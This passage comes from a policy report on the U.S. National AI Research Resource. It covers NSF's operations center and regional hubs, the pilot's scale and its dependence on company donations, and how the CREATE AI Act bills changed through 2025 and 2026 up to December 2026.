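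The center cannot use the award to buy or run the main computers, do its own research, or hold competitions for new resources, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). A program office inside NSF supervises the center and will review its performance after 24 months. NSF may renew the award for another five years.

This arrangement is close to the task force's design, with an outside operator under an NSF office, but its budget is much smaller. The center will receive an average of $7 million a year, compared with the $60 million or more that the task force proposed for the operator. NSF has therefore created much of the NAIRR's management without a statute, and it can undo that work the same way, since the center's funding depends on NSF's priorities and available money as well as on performance.

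### The regional hubs

On August 4, 2026, four weeks before it named the center's operators, NSF announced a $100 million program of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will form partnerships to give researchers and students more computing and to train people to use it. NSF presented the program as a response to a July 2026 report on science policy by Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP.

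The hubs are formally a separate NSF program, although the idea grew partly out of the pilot. In spring 2026 NSF was still calling them possible "regional NAIRR hubs". OpenMined's *Two Years In* traces the idea to a meeting of industry and philanthropy that discussed how states could pool resources, with Empire AI, a state-based consortium, as a leading example. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs, but NSF has not made them part of the NAIRR. The $100 million should therefore not count as NAIRR funding, even if NAIRR users later benefit from it.

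### Is the pilot too small to matter?

The pilot is tiny compared with company computing. Meta reported in July 2024 that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of H100 chip time, with up to 16,000 chips running at once. Leading companies have since built much larger systems. The federally supported systems on the pilot's January 2026 list had 1,360 H100-class chips. Voltage Park's donation of a million hours would have covered about 3% of Meta's training run.

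NSF funds large models separately from the pilot. It committed $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will build open models for science. NSF's share is two and a half times what it had reportedly invested in the pilot by mid-2025.

The main reply is that the NAIRR aims to give many researchers access, and most of them do not need to train a leading model. The work on knots and on coding assistants supports this, as does the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that uses a pilot system to let researchers examine the internal computations of large existing models. Such work can reveal weaknesses in AI systems at a small fraction of the cost of building one. The reply is much weaker for questions about how training at the largest scale changes a model's behavior, which outsiders can study only if a company gives them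 access.

But the pilot is also small for a program meant to provide broad access. It had reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch. The task force planned a system that could support 25,000 to 50,000 researchers from the start. Teams can have several members, but counting them individually would close only part of the gap. The objection about scale is therefore a better reason to expand the pilot than to abandon it.

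The Texas center is already building NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility at a total cost of about $457 million. Antypas expected the facility to begin operating in fiscal 2027. Dan Stanzione, the center's director, said it would provide computing for NAIRR users, although it will also serve other scientists.

### The risk of relying on donations

Donated resources can become unavailable. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause". They gave no reason, and the services may return. NVIDIA's $24 million of cloud computing was the largest priced item on NSF's list. NVIDIA and Microsoft together account for $50 million of the roughly $57 million in priced contributions, so much of the donated supply could be lost if either company withdrew.

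Donors also influence what research is possible. Anthropic reserved its offer for climate projects, and Meta supports research on its own Llama models. Company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Researchers who ask only for government resources can keep their proposals hidden from outside partners. This protects those who want to investigate a company's products, unless they need that company's credits to do the work.

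AI Now and Data & Society's complaint about subsidies applies less to the pilot because companies give it resources, but their warning about dependence applies more. A company can let researchers use its tools for free and later charge for them or withdraw them.

Refusing donations would also leave researchers with less to work with. Antypas concluded after the first year that the partnership gave them a much richer range of resources than the government could offer alone. Public machines do not last forever either, and Summit was missing from the pilot's January 2026 list. It would be safer for the government to pay for enough computing to keep existing projects running if a donor left, and to use donations for extra capacity. The operations center cannot do this with its $35 million, so the money would have to come from elsewhere in NSF's budget, from other agencies or from a new appropriation.

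## March 2025 to December 2026: the second CREATE AI Act and the 29 to 0 vote

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer introduced a new CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, on March 26, 2025. Obernolte took over as lead sponsor from Anna Eshoo, who had led the House effort since 2020 and left Congress in January. He was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill's chances, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*. A Senate version followed 13 months later.

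The House bill again drew more Democratic sponsors than Republican ones. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans as of September 2026, about half the first bill's total.

### A return to the 2023 text

Obernolte and Beyer mostly restored the 2023 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), rather than starting from the text that the Science Committee had approved six months earlier. The new bill again gave NSF one year to set up the NAIRR, and it left out the $430 million a year that the committee had authorized in 2024.

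The bill kept the three governing bodies, a Steering Subcommittee led by OSTP, a Program Management Office inside NSF and an outside Operating Entity, but the subcommittee would now review the budget instead of requesting it.

The new bill also kept the mandatory preference for research on safety, privacy, ethics and related topics. It again reserved a "significant percentage" of computing for this research without specifying the percentage. Civil rights, one of the topics listed in the 2023 bill, remained in the section's heading but was dropped from the list.

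The main addition was a one-sentence section that let the NAIRR accept cash, services and personal property (movable goods such as computers) from the private sector. The 2023 bill had provided only for in-kind contributions. Cash would be more useful than donated cloud time because the NAIRR could spend it on whatever researchers lacked. But companies have mostly given the pilot their own products, and the bill would not have changed their reasons for doing so. It also set no limit on how much a single donor could give.

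### The Senate's shorter version

Todd Young introduced S. 4441 on April 29, 2026, with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker. The same four senators had sponsored the 2023 bill. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) kept the one-year deadline but removed most of the governance provisions.

The bill has no Steering Subcommittee. A Program Management Office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which already runs the pilot, would develop the budget, write the policies and coordinate contributions. The Program Management Office could delegate tasks to one or more outside organizations "as needed", so NSF could operate the NAIRR itself. An advisory committee would assess the whole Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, including its management of the NAIRR, and would be exempt from the federal law on open advisory meetings.

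Like H.R. 2385, the Senate bill applies a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference, and makes someone responsible for compliance. Both bills also let the NAIRR keep the fees it charges, but the Senate bill is more explicit. Agencies must normally deposit the money they receive in the Treasury, and S. 4441 overrides that rule and lets the office spend the fees without a further appropriation.

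The bill does not authorize a specific sum or reserve computing for safety research. It has no provisions on safety, privacy or ethics, and it drops the mandatory reviews and audits that the Senate Commerce Committee had kept in 2024. NSF could still adopt such rules on its own, as it has for the pilot, and could also abandon them.

### The markup of June 25, 2026

The Science Committee took up H.R. 2385 fifteen months after its introduction, along with nine other AI bills. Obernolte offered a substitute, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to it on open-source and interoperable resources. Both passed by voice vote, and members then approved the bill 29 to 0, according to the committee. This was the first recorded vote on any version of the CREATE AI Act.

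Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chaired the committee, presented the ten bills as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. In his opening statement, he listed the about $194 billion in venture capital that went to American AI companies in 2025 among the country's strengths. Supporters of the NAIRR also see that investment as part of the problem, because it buys computing that universities cannot match.

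Obernolte made that argument himself. He told the committee that as computing needs grow, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He wanted such research to continue at universities too. His case was more modest than in 2024, when he promised that the bill would fix the problem of billion-dollar training costs.

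Zoe Lofgren, still the senior Democrat, welcomed the approval of all ten bills and hoped the House would take them up before the Congress ended. But she complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) that Republicans had defeated several Democratic proposals or kept them from consideration. Her colleague Luz Rivas of California said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment to it, Roll Call reported. None of these complaints concerned the NAIRR, but they suggest that there was more friction on the committee than in 2024, despite the unanimous votes.

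The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three endorsers: the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the nonprofit SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, which had also backed the first bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed the bill when it was introduced. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, said the bill would put research tools "into the hands of students, researchers, and entrepreneurs".

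### More than "conforming and technical" changes

Obernolte's substitute cut the bill from 27 pages to 13, and most of what it removed was substantive. The committee's record wrongly describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". A few changes do fit that description. For instance, the introduced bill defined the NAIRR by reference to a subsection that did not exist, and the substitute corrected the number. The committee used the same phrase for all eight substitutes it adopted that day, so the phrase was probably boilerplate and not an attempt to hide anything.

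The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) removed the deadline and restored the committee's 2024 condition that NSF's director first find the pilot successful. Like the 2024 text, it did not define success or set a date for the decision. The 2024 text had also made the duty depend on an appropriation, but Obernolte left that condition out.

The Steering Subcommittee, the Program Management Office and the advisory committees were all removed. NSF's director would oversee the NAIRR in coordination with an existing interagency committee on AI. The director could choose an Operating Entity through a merit-reviewed competition but would not have to. Anyone hired to run the system would need to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. That could be awkward for a university computing center, where some technical staff may be on visas.

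The substitute also reduced outside scrutiny. The introduced bill had required performance measures, an annual review of the operator and an independent assessment. Under the substitute, the Operating Entity would publish annual reports on the performance of the system it ran. The interagency committee would still have a general duty to assess federal AI programs, including this one, but nobody would have to commission an independent evaluation, and the pilot has no such requirement either.

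The substitute dropped the preference for safety research, including the optional priority in the 2024 text. NSF's director would have to review the NAIRR's resources, such as datasets and models, for concerns about ethics, privacy, security, safety and civil rights. The introduced bill had also required reviews of applications and audits of the research. The substitute refers to its section 5603 for how the new reviews would work, but that section covers only eligibility, open-source resources, fees and research security. New users would still receive training on safety, privacy and ethics, and civil rights returned to the list of topics.

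Obernolte told the committee that the NAIRR would help researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Under his substitute, whether they did so would depend on their interests and NSF's discretion.

The substitute loosened the list of required resources. The introduced bill, like the 2023 one, had required the NAIRR to offer commercial cloud services and programming access to AI models. The substitute required computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational materials, but did not specify where the computing should come from. This partly answers the complaint from AI Now and Data & Society that the NAIRR would subsidize large cloud companies, because NSF could now rely on public machines alone, though it could still choose commercial cloud services instead. NSF would still have to seek partners, including companies, to help provide in-kind contributions, but the substitute removed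 the explicit permission to accept cash.

Foushee's amendment concerns the related worry about dependence on one company's products. The substitute directed NSF to write guidelines encouraging that resources developed to administer the NAIRR be open source where practicable. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extended the guidelines to contributed resources and added interoperability across platforms. A researcher could then move work more easily if a donor left. The guidelines would only encourage these features, so a company could still donate a closed service.

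The most puzzling change concerns foreign ties. Earlier texts barred individuals who worked or acted for certain foreign governments. The substitute instead provides that an eligible institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, this could exclude every researcher at an American university with a campus in China. The sponsors may have meant to exclude only institutions based in countries of concern, but the bill already required institutions to be based in the United States.

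| | H.R. 2385 as introduced, March 2025 | S. 4441, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must act | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | If its director finds the pilot successful |
| Who runs the NAIRR | Operating Entity, under a Program Management Office and Steering Subcommittee | Program Management Office, with outside help as needed | NSF's director, who may choose an Operating Entity |
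| Money | No authorized sum; donations of cash, services and property | No authorized sum; in-kind contributions | No authorized sum; in-kind contributions |
| Safety and related research | Reserved share and priority | No provision | No reserved share or priority |
| Users | Universities, nonprofits, federal agencies, small businesses with federal funding | The same, plus Congress and legislative and judicial agencies | As introduced, minus institutions operating in countries of concern |
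| Fees | Free tier required; NAIRR keeps any fees | The same | The same |

The substitute brought the House closer to the Senate. Two of its three purposes for the NAIRR, and its description of what the system would do, match S. 4441 almost word for word. Unlike in 2024, neither chamber's text specified a dollar amount. The largest remaining difference was that the Senate text set a deadline, while the House text set a condition.

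### Does a mandate without money matter?

Critics can fairly ask what a law without funding would add, since NSF set up the pilot, recruited donors and chose an operations center without a CREATE AI Act. In May 2024, then NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan estimated that the agency could keep the pilot projects going for "a year, maybe more" and said it needed more funding, FedScoop reported. The pilot was still running more than two years later.

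Congress can also fund a program that has no authorizing law. Another bill at the June markup would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. Congress had already appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, although no statute authorized it.

Supporters of the CREATE AI Act reply that a statute would make the NAIRR permanent. This argument has some merit. The pilot outlived the executive order behind it because NSF chose to continue it, and a later director could end it. A program required by law would be harder to end, and NSF could cite that requirement in its annual budget requests.

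The bills would also give the NAIRR some support that does not depend on an authorized sum. It could keep the fees it charges, and under the House substitute, other agencies could contribute money or resources. The substitute would also require the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the system "as practicable and appropriate". These provisions are useful but small. The free tier would still need funding, and researchers who need free computing are unlikely to pay much in fees.

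The strength of this reply depends on which text becomes law. S. 4441 would create a firm duty with a deadline, so an administration that ignored it would break the law. The House substitute would create no duty to establish the NAIRR until NSF's director declared the pilot a success. A director who wanted to drop the program could delay that declaration indefinitely, and one who wanted to keep it could probably do so under existing law. The committee's version therefore offers much less permanence than its supporters claim.

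Even the Senate bill would not guarantee the NAIRR future funding, because the appropriations committees do not have to provide the sum a bill authorizes. An authorized sum does give them a target, however, and lets supporters measure any shortfall. Without one, NSF could comply by running a system no larger than the pilot.

The committee's discussion of CAISI may explain why the CREATE AI Act left out funding. The CAISI bill authorized $20 million a year, and Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million. Babin favored more money but wanted to avoid a figure that would "undermine future progress on the bill", and Obernolte withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call. If $100 million looked risky for a testing office that both parties wanted, $430 million for the NAIRR would have looked riskier. But nobody is on record giving this reason for the CREATE AI Act. Leaving out the money may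 have been a sensible way to get the bill passed, but it postponed the funding decision, which matters most to researchers.

### The NAIRR in larger AI bills

On April 27, 2026, Obernolte also introduced a broad package, H.R. 8516, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists it as referred to seven House committees. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *HR8516* reports that the package would require NSF to create a NAIRR within one year and would authorize $300 million a year for AI research at the Energy Department from fiscal 2027 through 2032. LegiScan's *US HB8516* shows that the bill was still in committee in early September.

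In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a still larger bill for public comment before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on the NAIRR. Roll Call reported that the draft would put both the NAIRR and CAISI into law, set rules for the most advanced AI models and override many state AI laws.

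A package could get the NAIRR through Congress, as the 2020 defense act did for the task force. But it could also tie a program that almost nobody opposes to some of the most disputed questions in AI policy, such as whether to override state laws. A fight over that question could delay the NAIRR. The separate CREATE AI Act avoids this risk, but House leaders have to find time for it.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

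Neither CREATE AI bill is known to have reached the floor of either chamber. As of early September, the last action LegiScan listed for H.R. 2385 was the committee's June vote. As of June, the only action FYI listed for S. 4441 was its introduction. None of the ten bills from the June markup had reached the House floor by September 17.

Part of the reason was that Congress returned in mid-September for a brief session and then left to campaign until mid-November, according to Shutt's *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The House did vote on September 16 to curb the costs of AI data centers, according to Santaliz's *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (2026). News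 From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on AI's electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only AI action that Congress could plausibly take before the election.

The CREATE AI Act was probably delayed because a research program without a deadline or an organized opponent was easy to put off. Disagreement over regulation slowed AI legislation in general. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. But this explains little about the CREATE AI Act, which regulates no company and supports a pilot that Trump's own AI Action Plan endorsed. A bill with a 29 to 0 committee vote would also suit the House shortcut that requires a two-thirds majority.

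The annual defense authorization act was again the most obvious last chance for the NAIRR, but by early December there was no word that negotiators had included it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would then have to introduce new ones, and the Science Committee's vote would not carry over.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. They will chair the committees that handle the bill, and most of its House cosponsors in both Congresses have been Democrats. That should improve the bill's chances of a floor vote, though Trump could still veto it. Democrats will also lead the appropriations committees, where they can seek more money for the NAIRR whether or not a CREATE AI Act becomes law.
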